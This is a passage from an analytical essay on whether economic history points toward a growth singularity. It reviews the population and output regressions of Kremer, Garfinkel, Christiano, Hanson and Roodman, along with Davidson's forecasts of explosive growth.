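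Garfinkel also compared how closely an exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve with b fixed at 1 fitted the figures. The exponential curve fitted better from 5000 BC until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution. Once he included 10,000 BC, both fitted about equally badly.

Kremer had already tried successively longer samples and reached a more favourable conclusion. Without weights, population became a significant predictor of its own growth by 4000 BC and remained one until the second century AD. It then lost and regained significance several times, which Kremer blamed on disasters such as the Mongol conquests, the Black Death and the fall of China's Ming dynasty. With weights, population was significant at every date after 4000 BC. But Kremer's samples began a million years ago, so they included the extremely slow growth of hunter-gatherer populations. A single rise in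 the growth rate when farming began could produce his result without any further acceleration.

Garfinkel gave a similar example for the industrial era, in which population doesn't grow at all before 1700 and then grows at a steady 2% a year. The growth rate changes only once, yet the regression gives an exponent significantly above zero because the fast growth coincides with the larger populations. Even precise estimates therefore can't show whether growth accelerated over a long period or jumped once if they include the industrial era.

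The early data do not establish that growth was exponential. A test can fail to detect acceleration because there was none, or because the observations are too few and too noisy to reveal it. Garfinkel's interval includes zero, but it also includes 0.3 and 0.4, either of which would mean accelerating growth.

Random errors also make acceleration harder to find. If a compiler sets the population too low at one date, growth from that date to the next will look too fast. This makes small populations appear to grow rapidly, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Kremer used this point to argue that his positive result was stronger than it looked. For the same reason, Garfinkel's weak result may understate the true exponent.

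### Roodman on the exponent and the errors

In a discussion with Garfinkel in the comments, David Roodman first objected that what matters is whether B is above zero, not whether it equals 1. His own estimate of B for world output since 10,000 BC was about 0.55, which still leads to a singularity. He argued that a test that rejects 1 might show that Kremer was wrong, but economic history could still point toward a singularity.

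Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism." He had begun by testing B = 1 and later revised parts of the document to test B above zero, but never revised the whole document. This inconsistency affects his discussion of radiocarbon evidence more than the regression, which estimated the exponent freely. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is slightly above the top of Garfinkel's interval for data to 1700, but it uses data on output rather than population and includes the industrial era, so the two estimates don't directly conflict.

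Roodman's other objection was that few people in this debate say what kind of errors their models allow. A model of population might take the form

y = f(t) + e

where f is the proposed curve and e is the error, the gap between the curve and the actual figure. If e can be anything, every curve fits. Roodman's example was the Manhattan skyline: one could propose it as the true path of world population and let e absorb all the differences. The claim becomes testable only if one also says how the errors should behave, for instance that an error at one date should tell us nothing about the error at the next. Suppose an S-shaped curve predicts almost no growth after 1950, but population keeps rising. All the later errors will be positive, and this pattern shows that the curve is wrong.

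Kremer had run checks of this kind, and Roodman credited him for it, but the results were not entirely reassuring. In most of his regressions, errors in neighbouring periods tended to be similar. Kremer thought a break around 200 BC might explain this, and suggested that people had earlier been spreading into new land or that biological evolution had played a part. The break might also reflect a change in the evidence. According to Kremer, McEvedy and Jones based their figures before 200 BC on archaeology and anthropology, and their later ones mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses.

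Garfinkel accepted this objection too, and said he had never stated what would count as confirmation. He then proposed that an estimate of b significantly below 0.5 would count against the hypothesis if it came from perfectly accurate data for 5000 BC to 1700 and a realistic treatment of random shocks. His own interval only just reached 0.5, but his data were far from perfect. He had also assumed simple bell-curve errors, and he acknowledged that Roodman's treatment of shocks might give a different answer. He wrote that the regression had little effect on his views in either direction.

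Roodman conceded some points too. He thought it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that those episodes were all in the past. He also doubted that sophisticated statistics could add much to verbal argument when the data were so poor.

### Christiano's calculation

Christiano thought that a regression on many separate growth rates was a bad way to look for acceleration, because it is so sensitive to noise. He preferred to compare average growth over the longest possible periods. Suppose there was fivefold growth between AD 1 and 1700, which is about right for world output in Roodman's figures. If growth had been equally fast for the previous 10,000 years, that earlier period would contain 10,000/1,700, or about 5.9, stretches of fivefold growth:

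5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

With 170 million people in AD 1 and income per person roughly constant, only about 13,000 people could have been alive in 10,000 BC. That is impossible, because humans already lived on every continent except Antarctica by then. If the fivefold figure is right, average growth before AD 1 must have been much slower than average growth after it.

Christiano also showed how much depends on the fivefold figure. If the estimate for AD 1 is wrong by 50%, there might have been only a doubling in the 1,500 years to AD 1500. The same calculation then gives

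2^(10,000/1,500) ≈ 100

Starting again from 170 million people in AD 1, this implies 1.7 million in 10,000 BC, well within HYDE's range of 0.2 to 8.6 million. A constant average growth rate is now quite believable. Christiano conceded that errors of this size were plausible, and that we don't have good enough data to know whether growth had been accelerating much leading up to the Industrial Revolution.

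The result for Kremer's population figures falls between the two. They rise 3.6-fold from AD 1 to 1700. At that rate, population would have grown 1,800-fold over the 10,000 years before AD 1, from a starting population of about 90,000, which is still far too low. But from 5000 BC to AD 1, the same rate implies a 43-fold increase, close to the 34-fold increase in Kremer's series. Nearly all the acceleration that this method detects in Kremer's figures therefore comes from the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC, the same observation that determined the result of Garfinkel's weighted regression.

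Both men's accounts could fit that observation. If growth accelerates continuously, slow growth in 10,000 BC is expected because the population was small. If growth changed in a few large steps, the slow period came before farming had spread widely enough to affect the total. Garfinkel added that faster growth in one stretch of history might just be noise, so he wanted a regression that allowed for constant growth with random variation around it.

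They also disagreed about which centuries should count most. Christiano expected accelerations to come after a certain number of doublings rather than a certain number of years. Kremer's population series has only a third of a doubling in the 5,000 years before 5000 BC, but about three in the 290 years from 1700 to 1990. Counting by doublings therefore makes modern history much of the evidence, and growth in that period rose over several centuries rather than all at once.

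Garfinkel replied that data from after 1500 can't show which theory is right, since every theory of the Industrial Revolution is meant to explain why growth rose then. Even a single transition could have taken a few hundred years and produced a messy curve. He also noted that the period began with an unusual event, the spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas through Europe and Asia after Columbus. These crops let farmers use land that suited wheat and rice poorly, which may explain much of the population growth that finally made his exponent significant around 1750.

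Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Someone forecasting today has no reason to discard three centuries of modern data, and Garfinkel agreed that doing so would waste valuable information, but those data can't be used to test whether the Industrial Revolution was foreseeable. On that question, Garfinkel leaned towards a one-off transition, mainly because of what economic historians have written about the period, though he considered a noisy long-run acceleration about equally plausible on the available evidence.

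Christiano and Garfinkel disagreed less about the future. Christiano did not think the record made a takeoff likely soon, and he summed up what it implied as "maybe, maybe not." Garfinkel thought that even if growth had moved in steps, two jumps in human history would be reason enough to put the chance of at least one more, at some unspecified date, above 50%.

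## Hanson's model: history as a series of exponential growth modes

Garfinkel thought growth might have moved in steps, and he called Robin Hanson's series of exponential growth modes the neatest version of that idea. Hanson first circulated the model in 1998 and revised it in May 2000. It estimates how fast output grew under hunting, farming and industry, and how abrupt the changes between them were. Hanson then used the pattern to forecast another mode, in which the world economy might double every couple of weeks.

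### The data

Hanson's series for world output has 54 data points and begins in two million BC. Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, credits Hanson as the first to look at output, rather than population, over such a long period. From 10,000 BC onward, Hanson used DeLong's output estimates. For earlier dates, DeLong had relied on forty-year-old speculations by Deevey. Hanson replaced these with two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people in two million BC, based on genetic evidence, and about half a million around 750,000 BC.

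The hunting mode therefore rests on very little evidence. Growing from 10,000 people to the 4 million that McEvedy and Jones guessed for 10,000 BC takes 8.6 doublings in 1.99 million years, or one every 230,000 years. This is also the doubling time for hunting in Hanson's first model.

DeLong estimated that about three-quarters of today's spending goes to kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied the growth in output per person since then by an extra factor of four, which he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. The adjustment adds two doublings, or about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year for two centuries. DeLong also published a series without it, but Hanson used the adjusted one, which increases the contrast between farming and industry.

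### Combining the modes

In Hanson's first version, world output W is a sum of terms that each double at a fixed interval:

W(t) = c₁·2^(t/d₁) + c₂·2^(t/d₂) + …

Each term has a size c and a doubling time d. A faster term eventually overtakes a slower one, however small it starts.

Hanson needed four exponential terms for a good fit, though he could name only three modes. The extra term doubles every 58 years. It became the largest term in 1730, and industry overtook it in 1903. Hanson found it hard to interpret and thought the model needed it only because the growth rate had risen too gradually to fit a single switch from farming to industry.

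His second version lets the data determine how abrupt each transition was. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If a is very large, output roughly equals the larger mode, so growth jumps as soon as y overtakes x. If a is close to zero, the transition takes extremely long. Total growth is an average of the two modes' growth rates, with weights proportional to x^a and y^a. A small a brings the weights closer together, so the new mode speeds up total growth long before it is as large as the old one, and the old mode continues to slow growth long afterwards.

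| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Growth in output, sum | Doubling time, CES | Growth in output, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 420-fold | 224,000 years | 480-fold |
| Farming | 860 years | 180-fold | 909 years | 190-fold |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 9-fold | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | over 78-fold | 6.3 years | over 580-fold |

To calculate the growth in output within each mode, Hanson divided output at the end of the mode by what the earlier modes alone would have produced. The industrial figures are minimums because that mode has not ended.

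Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggested that farming replaced hunting quickly because the two competed for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming.

With these values, farming's weight in total growth rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, less than three farming doublings. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to make the same rise, from roughly 1800 to 2230, or 68 industrial doublings. Industry does not outweigh farming until 2020. Hanson acknowledged that this makes little sense if "farming" means agriculture, since much of the modern non-farm economy would have to belong to the farming mode.

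Because the transition was so gradual, it began early. Hanson's CES estimates imply that growth rose from 0.13% a year in 1500 to 0.22% in 1600 and 0.47% in 1700. Someone in 1700 with accurate figures for total output would have seen growth more than triple in two centuries. But they could easily have taken this for a temporary boom, because the errors in Hanson's fits are mostly slow swings that last 500 to 1,500 years. They also couldn't have learned from total output that growth was heading towards 11% a year, the rate at which output doubles every 6.3 years.

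Both versions fit the record closely. Hanson reported average errors of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES version, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which went to infinity in 2004. However, each of his versions has eight adjustable parameters, while the hyperbolic curve has three.

### A small, fast sector in a slow economy

Suppose an economy doubles every 900 years, except for a new sector that starts at 0.1% of output and doubles every nine years. The last column of the table shows how much larger total output is than if everything had grown at the old rate.

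| Year | New sector's share | Growth of total output per year | Extra output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0% |
| 30 | 1% | 0.15% | 1% |
| 45 | 3% | 0.31% | 3% |
| 60 | 9% | 0.75% | 10% |
| 75 | 23% | 1.9% | 30% |
| 90 | 49% | 3.8% | 95% |

A forecaster with perfect yearly totals would notice growth nearly doubling in the first 30 years, but premodern totals were never that accurate. Even for 1700, HYDE's estimate of world population has an error range of ±25%. The new sector doesn't add 25% to output until about year 73, and by then it needs only two more doublings to make up half the economy.

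A forecaster who measured the new sector separately would see it growing by 8% a year from the start. They could calculate that it would reach half of output in about 91 years, and that total growth would then approach 8%. This forecast assumes that the sector won't slow down. Hanson noted that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow as the economy's total size begins to limit them. Someone watching individual sectors would therefore get many false alarms.

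Hanson's four-term fit is a real example of this problem. It implies that in 1700 the industrial term made up about 0.04% of output and added 0.002 percentage points to annual growth, while the unnamed 58-year term already made up about 40% of output. A forecaster who had somehow separated out that 58-year term would have expected growth to rise to about 1.2% a year and stay there, but in Hanson's data, output grew 3.7% a year in the twentieth century.

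It is also hard to know which sector to watch. Hanson looked for something that had been doubling every 6 to 15 years since before the transition, and suggested science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. But between 1650 and 1750 journals had doubled only every 30 years, so even someone in 1750 who knew to watch them would have underestimated how fast the economy would grow. Hanson had two more centuries of data when he chose science, and he called the link weak. Other measures he cited had different doubling times, such as 20 years for important discoveries and ten for the number of American engineers.

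### The forecast of a faster mode

To forecast the next transition, Hanson assumed that two quantities are drawn from the same distribution each time: how many times output doubles within a mode, and how much faster the next mode grows. He also included the growth of the largest animal brains as a possible earlier mode. Their size had doubled about every 34 million years for 550 million years, or 16 times in total.

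In the CES version, the hunting economy grew about 160 times as fast as brains had, farming 240 times as fast as hunting, and industry 150 times as fast as farming. After another speedup of similar size, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The four-term sum gives a much wider range of doubling times, from less than three weeks to four years, because it splits the industrial transition into two smaller steps.

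The predicted date of the next transition also varies. If the industrial mode contained as many doublings of output as farming or hunting, the CES version would put the transition in 1976 or 1996. Matching the number of doublings in brain growth instead moves it to 2072. When Hanson counted each term's doublings only while that term was the largest, he got 2067, 2075 and 2120.

In an illustration where the new mode doubles output every 2.3 weeks, it raises the economy's growth rate by less than 0.4% in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 output has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Someone watching only total output would have about six years' warning.

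Hanson made the forecast conditional on the economy having a faster mode left to enter, and on new transitions resembling old ones. His confidence changed between versions. In June 1998, he announced the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, writing that the economy might enter a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The May 2000 revision called a dramatic change within a century likely. The final version, as quoted by Cold Takes, said only that the economy "could" see one, with a doubling time of two weeks or less. Its abstract said that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode.

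That last hedge is the most appropriate, because there are so few transitions and their estimated sizes depend so much on guesses about early history. Suppose the growth from 10,000 people to 4 million had started in 200,000 BC instead of two million BC. The hunting economy would then have doubled about every 22,000 years, and the change to farming would have sped up growth only 24-fold. A similar speedup now would give a doubling time of about three months. According to the Cold Takes post, Hanson's extrapolation is a reasonable best guess if growth modes follow a regular pattern, but there is no strong reason to expect that they do.

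### Hanson's checks, and the same rule in 1700

Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth. Its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time was 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years estimated from the full data. But it put the date when industry would outweigh farming at 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the models were less reliable about timing than about growth rates. By 1900, though, the Industrial Revolution was more than a century old, so this test doesn't show whether anyone could have foreseen it.

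Hanson's CES estimates allow a test of his forecasting rule as of 1700. By then farming had been the main growth mode for about 6,550 years, or 7.2 doublings. The next mode would arrive around AD 3200 if farming lasted 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, or around AD 9700 if it lasted 16, as brain growth did. The earlier speed-ups imply that output in the new mode would double every four to six years.

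This forecaster would have been right to expect a faster mode, but would have missed its date by over a thousand years and overestimated its speed. Even in DeLong's adjusted figures, output has doubled only about every 15 years. The exercise also favors the rule, because it uses modern estimates of how fast the farming economy grew. The error in the date is only 1.3 doublings, which took twelve centuries under farming but would take about 20 years at the modern rate. If there is another transition, the rule could therefore date it much more closely than it could have dated the last one.

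The CES version has predicted growth poorly since 2000. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson wrote that the industrial transition was not over and that the economy was slowly approaching a doubling time of six years. His parameters imply that growth should have risen from about 3.9% a year in 1960 to 5.0% in 2000 and 5.5% in 2020. But in the 2020 discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano described the previous forty years as a period of slowing growth.

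Hanson also compared the model with archaeology in *Testing My Growth Model*. He expected growth to have sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900, and he rejected the idea of a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cited stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages.

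These finds suggest that new ways of life had long beginnings, but they don't measure growth. They also fit poorly with the CES estimates, in which the change to farming was the sharp one and took about 2,400 years, not 95,000.

A different post, *Flexible Law Wins*, presents both transitions as sudden. Hanson wrote there that growth was steady beforehand, and that doubling times then fell more than 150-fold within a quarter of the old doubling time, which would be about 230 years for industry. In the CES version, the middle part of the transition alone takes nearly twice as long. Hanson also argued that another transition was overdue, judging by the number of doublings in earlier modes. But a missed date could equally mean that modes don't last for a regular number of doublings, and two or three earlier modes are too few to tell which is right.

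### Objections to the growth-modes picture

Christiano's objection to the extra parameters applies even if a series of exponentials is as plausible in general as continuous acceleration. There are many more ways to choose eight numbers than three, so any particular choice starts out less probable. He also thought three exponentials fit the centuries after 1500 "terribly." Hanson's own results support that judgment, since a sum of three terms fit visibly worse than a sum of four. The CES version fits better, but only because it stretches the industrial transition over so many centuries that it looks much like continuous acceleration.

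Garfinkel replied that a real transition need not look like the sum of two exponentials, especially in world totals, because new methods spread unevenly from place to place. He didn't insist that growth within each era was exponential either. He thought the most likely alternative to hyperbolic growth was that each era's growth was irregular but stayed below a rough ceiling. Foragers on the move, for instance, couldn't accumulate much capital, while farmers could build up herds and clear land.

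This is a fair defence of the idea that growth moved in steps, but it leaves us without most of what made Hanson's model useful for forecasting. If a transition can take almost any shape, we can't use growth between 1500 and 1700 to test whether one was under way. And if growth within each era wasn't exponential, we have less reason to trust forecasts based on how many times the economy doubled in each one.

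The two also disagreed about why growth should come in steps. Garfinkel listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including their energy sources, transport, education and financial institutions. Christiano answered that a long list makes a sudden change less likely unless something caused all the items to change together, because growth would rise gradually if they changed at different times. Garfinkel thought that many of them had changed within the same few centuries, and that historians often linked them causally, even if nobody had a satisfying explanation for the whole.

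Christiano found the case for a step at the start of farming more convincing. Total food is the sum of what people forage and what they farm, so growth could speed up noticeably once farming supplied a large share. Testing whether it did requires archaeological evidence on early farming.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) gives mixed support to the growth-modes model. It finds that population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BC, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated, and around 1693 it switched to a still faster pattern. The switch supports a break before industrialization, but the acceleration between 3000 BC and 1693 is evidence against a single farming mode with a constant growth rate. The early exponential growth is weak evidence for the model because it could be a result of how the compilers filled gaps in the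 data. The study also dates the switch using data that nobody had in 1693.

Roodman objected that Hanson's model has no theory behind it. It makes growth depend on the calendar, whereas a theory should explain how the economy's state at one moment leads to its state at the next. Taken literally, the model also implies that every later revolution had already begun, on a tiny scale, two million years ago. In the four-term fit, the industrial term in AD 1000 was about a billion billion times smaller than in 1903 and amounted to far less than one person's output.

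As a partial answer, Hanson had suggested that a new mode might be unable to start until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy might have more chances to discover one. Either idea would make transitions depend on the state of the economy, but he included neither in the equations he fitted.

Roodman also pointed out that a series of growth modes leads to a singularity too, which is the feature that makes hyperbolic curves hard to believe. If each mode is more than a hundred times as fast as the last and lasts for a similar number of doublings, it lasts less than a hundredth as long. With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the next mode would complete eight doublings in about 18 weeks. The one after that would last less than a day, and all the later modes together would take only minutes more. Hanson thought an infinite series unreasonable.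 He expected growth to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of the next transition, even if the economy took two years to double in the new mode.

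## Roodman's model: accelerating growth with random shocks

Roodman's model ties growth to the size of the economy, as Kremer's does and Hanson's growth modes do not, and adds random shocks. He wrote the paper in June 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated growth to 1820, about 95% of the simulated economies ended up smaller than the real one.

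### Why shocks need a different equation

If a windfall makes one of two identical economies 25% larger, the gap stays at 25% under exponential growth, because both economies still grow at the same percentage rate. Under hyperbolic growth the gap widens, because the larger economy grows at a higher percentage rate. Suppose an economy of size 100 grows by 20% a century, and the growth rate rises in proportion to size (B = 1). Economies of size 150 and 120 will then grow by 30% and 24% over the next century. After three centuries their sizes are about 418 and 268, and the lead has grown from 25% to 56%.

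This compounding is why Roodman objected to Kremer's regression, which adds the same simple kind of random error to every interval, however long. Such errors can't correctly describe both five-year periods and decades, because a shock in the first five years changes growth in the next five.

Roodman's remedy was to shrink the interval to an instant. He used a diffusion equation, a tool that financial economists apply to prices that move randomly all the time:

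dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2) dW

Here dY is the change in output Y during an instant dt. The terms in brackets are the predictable part of growth. The last term is the shock, in which dW is a random step whose variance is proportional to dt. Adding up these changes gives a probability distribution for output after any interval, so one equation can cover both the 5,000 years between the two oldest figures in Roodman's series and the nine years between the two latest.

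| Parameter | Meaning | Preferred estimate |
|---|---|---|
| s | How strongly existing output feeds further growth | 0.000147 |
| B | The scale effect | 0.552 |
| δ | Constant yearly gain or loss at any size | −0.000034 |
| σ | Strength of the random shocks | 0.00457 |

These values apply to output in billions of 1990 dollars. The estimate of δ means a loss of about 0.003% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Buildings and machines wear out far faster, but Roodman thought such a low rate could make sense if ideas are the stock that matters in the long run.

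Roodman chose the form of the random term partly for convenience. With this form, Y^(−B) follows an equation that William Feller studied in 1951, and the exact probability distribution is known. He could therefore calculate directly which parameter values made the recorded history most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

Because of this convenient restriction, B controls both how fast growth accelerates and how large the shocks are. With the preferred estimates, a typical one-year shock changes output by about 2% in 1700 and 10% in 2019. The 2019 figure is too high, since annual growth in Roodman's data stayed between about −1% and 7% from 1950 to 2019. Roodman acknowledged that the restriction might make the model misjudge how random economic history has been.

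To compare his maximum likelihood method with Kremer's, Roodman generated artificial histories from his own equation, with B set at 0.552, and used both methods to estimate B from each one. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 with Kremer's method and 0.05 with Roodman's. Roodman noted that his method was bound to do better, because the artificial data came from the model it assumes. The exercise measures how much precision his method adds if that model is right, but doesn't test the model itself.

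### The fit since 10,000 BC

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. The estimate is well below the value of 1 that Garfinkel mainly tested. When the model starts from output in 2019, its median date for the finite-time singularity is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Roodman read this date as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could surge or collapse, rather than taking it literally.

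The date is much less certain when the simulation starts in 10,000 BC. The median singularity is in AD 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. In one set of twenty simulated histories that differed only in their random shocks, one economy reached infinity by 3000 BC, while others hadn't by AD 5000. Someone in 10,000 BC who knew the right equation and parameters could therefore have expected growth to speed up eventually, but couldn't have dated the takeoff to within several thousand years.

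Roodman also gave a theoretical reason for treating the date as a matter of chance. He simulated an economy with no random shocks, in which output feeds the growth of technology, capital, population and skills, which in turn raise output. Two versions started with the same population, but their starting levels of technology, capital and skills differed by 0.3%. One economy fell into permanent poverty, while the other barely grew for a long time and then exploded around 1800. Roodman chose the starting values to produce that date. If such small differences can determine whether and when an economy takes off, a simpler equation with random shocks may be a reasonable substitute for the full system.

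Actual output since 10,000 BC stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated paths. But this match is partly circular, like the straight line in Roodman's graph of output.

He also compared the model with exponential growth subject to random shocks, by setting s to zero so that growth no longer depended on size. The data since 10,000 BC overwhelmingly reject this version, with a test statistic of 61.7 against a threshold of 3.8 at the usual 5% level. But the test would also reject exponential growth if growth had stepped up only once, around 1800. And because the data run to 2019, the result doesn't show that someone in 1700 could have ruled out exponential growth, something Garfinkel's regression could not do.

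### Forecasting 1820 from 1700

To test the model on data not used to fit it, Roodman estimated its parameters from the 24 output figures for 10,000 BC to 1700. Because so few figures leave the parameters uncertain, he drew slightly different values for each simulation from the range that the estimates allowed. Each simulation started from actual output in 1700, $397 billion, and added growth and random shocks in small steps until 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, fell at the 95th percentile of his 10,000 simulations, so about 500 of them ended with higher output. Growth at the average rate of 1500–1700 would have brought output to about $500 billion.

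Roodman described the model as "surprised" by the 1820 figure, meaning that it fell far from the middle of the simulated distribution. Even when a model is correct, one observation in twenty should land above the 95th percentile by chance. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman put the p-value at about 0.1, counting equally extreme low outcomes as well as high ones. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they reject a model, so the 1820 result is weak evidence against the model on its own.

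The next two results strengthen the case. Roodman refitted the model with the 1820 figure included, simulated forward to 1870, and then did the same from 1870 to 1913. Both times, actual output was again above the 90th percentile. Because each simulation starts from the latest actual figure, the high output of 1820 doesn't by itself make the later figures look high. If the model were correct, each percentile would be independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, so the chance that three particular percentiles would all exceed 90 is one in a thousand.

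That number exaggerates the evidence if one picks out the three high values only after seeing the results. Roodman's test covers 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, and the chance of three such values in a row somewhere among them is about 1%. But the Industrial Revolution was the obvious place to look for a break, so the fair figure is probably between 0.1% and 1%. Roodman concluded that growth in the nineteenth century had probably broken with the past. He had asked whether the great economic revolutions could be noise around a smooth acceleration, and within his model the answer for the Industrial Revolution was no. The test can't answer the question for farming, because the fitting procedure often fails on data that end before about 1500.

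Fitting the model to data through 2019 gives quite different parameters. With these parameters and no shocks, output grows from $397 billion in 1700 to about $690 billion in 1820, only 7% below the actual figure. The Industrial Revolution therefore seems to start at nearly the right time when the model is fitted to data that include it. When fitted to earlier data, the same model gave output that high only a small chance.

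The 95th percentile means that a forecaster using this model in 1700 would have given about a 5% chance to output as high as it was in 1820. The date and size of the acceleration would have surprised them, but they might still have expected growth to rise later or more slowly. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Roodman's colleague Davidson (2021) counted the result as evidence for a step up in growth around the Industrial Revolution, though he also thought it likely that a larger economy had led to faster growth over the long run.

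### How much the estimates depend on the data

The singularity stays in the twenty-first century across all of Roodman's alternative datasets for output.

| Output data | B | Median singularity |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BC, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From one million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
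| From one million BC, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred data, early output lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred data, early output raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's output estimates, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Roodman preferred one figure per decade because annual data include booms and recessions. In his equation, the next value of output depends only on the current one. But output often falls back towards its trend after a good year, which can make the estimated scale effect too weak.

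When Roodman raised or lowered the early figures, he changed the oldest by the largest proportion, multiplying or dividing them by about 2.7, and hardly changed the newest. This is a severe test of the effect of a general bias in the ancient estimates, but it doesn't test the effect of an error at a single date, such as AD 1. None of these variations tests the forecast from 1700, because they all include data from the industrial era.

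When the sample starts a million years ago and uses annual data after 1950, the model gives a 98% probability that humanity would never reach a singularity. In the fitted equation, steady losses outweigh growth whenever output is below about $77 million a year, and Roodman's estimate for one million BC is only $50 million. Of 99 simulated histories, one took off within a quarter of a million years and the others never escaped decline. One possible explanation is that our species was very lucky. Roodman also considered the simpler explanation that the model leaves out too much, since it applies the same parameters before and after people developed language. He preferred to start in 10,000 BC partly for this reason.

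The model works much worse for world income per person. When Roodman fitted it to this series, the estimate of B rose to 1.70, and the median path from 10,000 BC reached infinity before 6600 BC. Income per person hardly changed for most of history and then rose very quickly. An equation with a single variable can match that late rise only with a strong scale effect, but that effect makes most simulated economies take off thousands of years too early.

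Roodman had warned that the model suited income per person less well, because people and technology together produce growth in income, and income per person can't represent both. Modeling a Malthusian economy takes at least two interacting variables. Still, the failure matters for the Industrial Revolution, whose most distinctive result was a lasting rise in income per person. The fit for world population resembles the one for output, with a B of 0.56, but the median date of the singularity is later, in 2175, because births have fallen so much.

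The preferred fit for output also fails one of Roodman's checks. If the model were correct, a high percentile at one date wouldn't make a high percentile at the next more likely, but neighbouring percentiles are too similar (p = 0.007). They rise from 1820 to 1913 and fall steadily from 1960.

### Slow growth since 1960 and Davidson's adjustment

The next table compares actual growth in each period with the rate that the preferred equation gives, without shocks, for output at the start of that period.

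| Period | Rate from the equation | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1700 | 0.32% | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The fitted curve runs below actual growth from 1700 until the 1970s and above it since then. The model did worse when Roodman refitted it at each date using only earlier data, because it extrapolated from the fast growth of the industrial era without data on the slowdown that followed. In that test, Roodman described the results since 1960 as low, and the four since 1990 stand out. The slowdown also delayed the predicted singularity, which moved from 2031 to 2047 when he extended the end of the data from 2000 to 2019.

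Davidson traced the recent errors to how the model handles slow growth. The equation sets the growth rate according to the size of the economy, and treats any shortfall as a random shock that has no bearing on growth in the following years. The model therefore forecasts an immediate return to the fitted curve, however long growth has been slow. Its median forecast for growth in 2019 was 7.1%, but output grew by about 3%. Its median forecast for 2020 was also about 7%.

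This gap has a large effect on the predicted date, because hyperbolic growth spends most of its time at low growth rates. With B at 0.55, the growth rate takes about 45 years to rise from 2% to 4%, but only 13 years to rise from 7% to 14%. Without shocks, output reaches infinity in about 26 years from a starting growth rate of 7.1%, 52 years from 3.5% and 91 years from 2%.

Davidson used growth of 30% a year as his threshold for "explosive growth". In Roodman's model, the median date for the first year of such growth is 2043, with a 10% chance that it comes by 2034 and a 90% chance by 2065. When Davidson scaled down the model's growth rate at every step so that it started from 2% in 2020, the median moved to about 2110. Another method gave dates between 2120 and 2140. However, 2% is roughly the recent growth rate of the richest economies, while world output had grown by about 3.5% a year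 over the previous two decades. Starting from 3.5% is fairer for a model of world output, and it still delays the median by three decades, to about 2075.

Davidson also built a model in which each period's growth rate depends on the previous one. It divides history into periods in which output rises 1.6-fold and calculates the ratio of each period's growth rate to the one before. To forecast, it repeatedly multiplies the latest growth rate by one of these ratios, chosen at random with recent ratios somewhat more likely. The median date for 30% growth is 2093, with a 10% chance that it comes by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never comes. Most of the delay relative to Roodman's model comes from this dependence on the previous growth rate. Davidson thought that his model overcorrects, because one slow period lowers the forecast for every later period, and that the truth probably lies between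 the two models. Accounting for his other objection, that the feedback loop behind the acceleration broke when richer people began having fewer children, would delay the date further.

A model in which growth rates persist would not have forecast better in 1700. In Roodman's data, output grew by 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century and 0.13% in the seventeenth. If growth had stayed at the seventeenth-century rate, output in 1820 would have been about $460 billion, even further below the actual $741 billion. Assuming that recent growth will continue brings the forecast closer to the present, but in 1700 it would have been a reason to expect slow growth over the next century.

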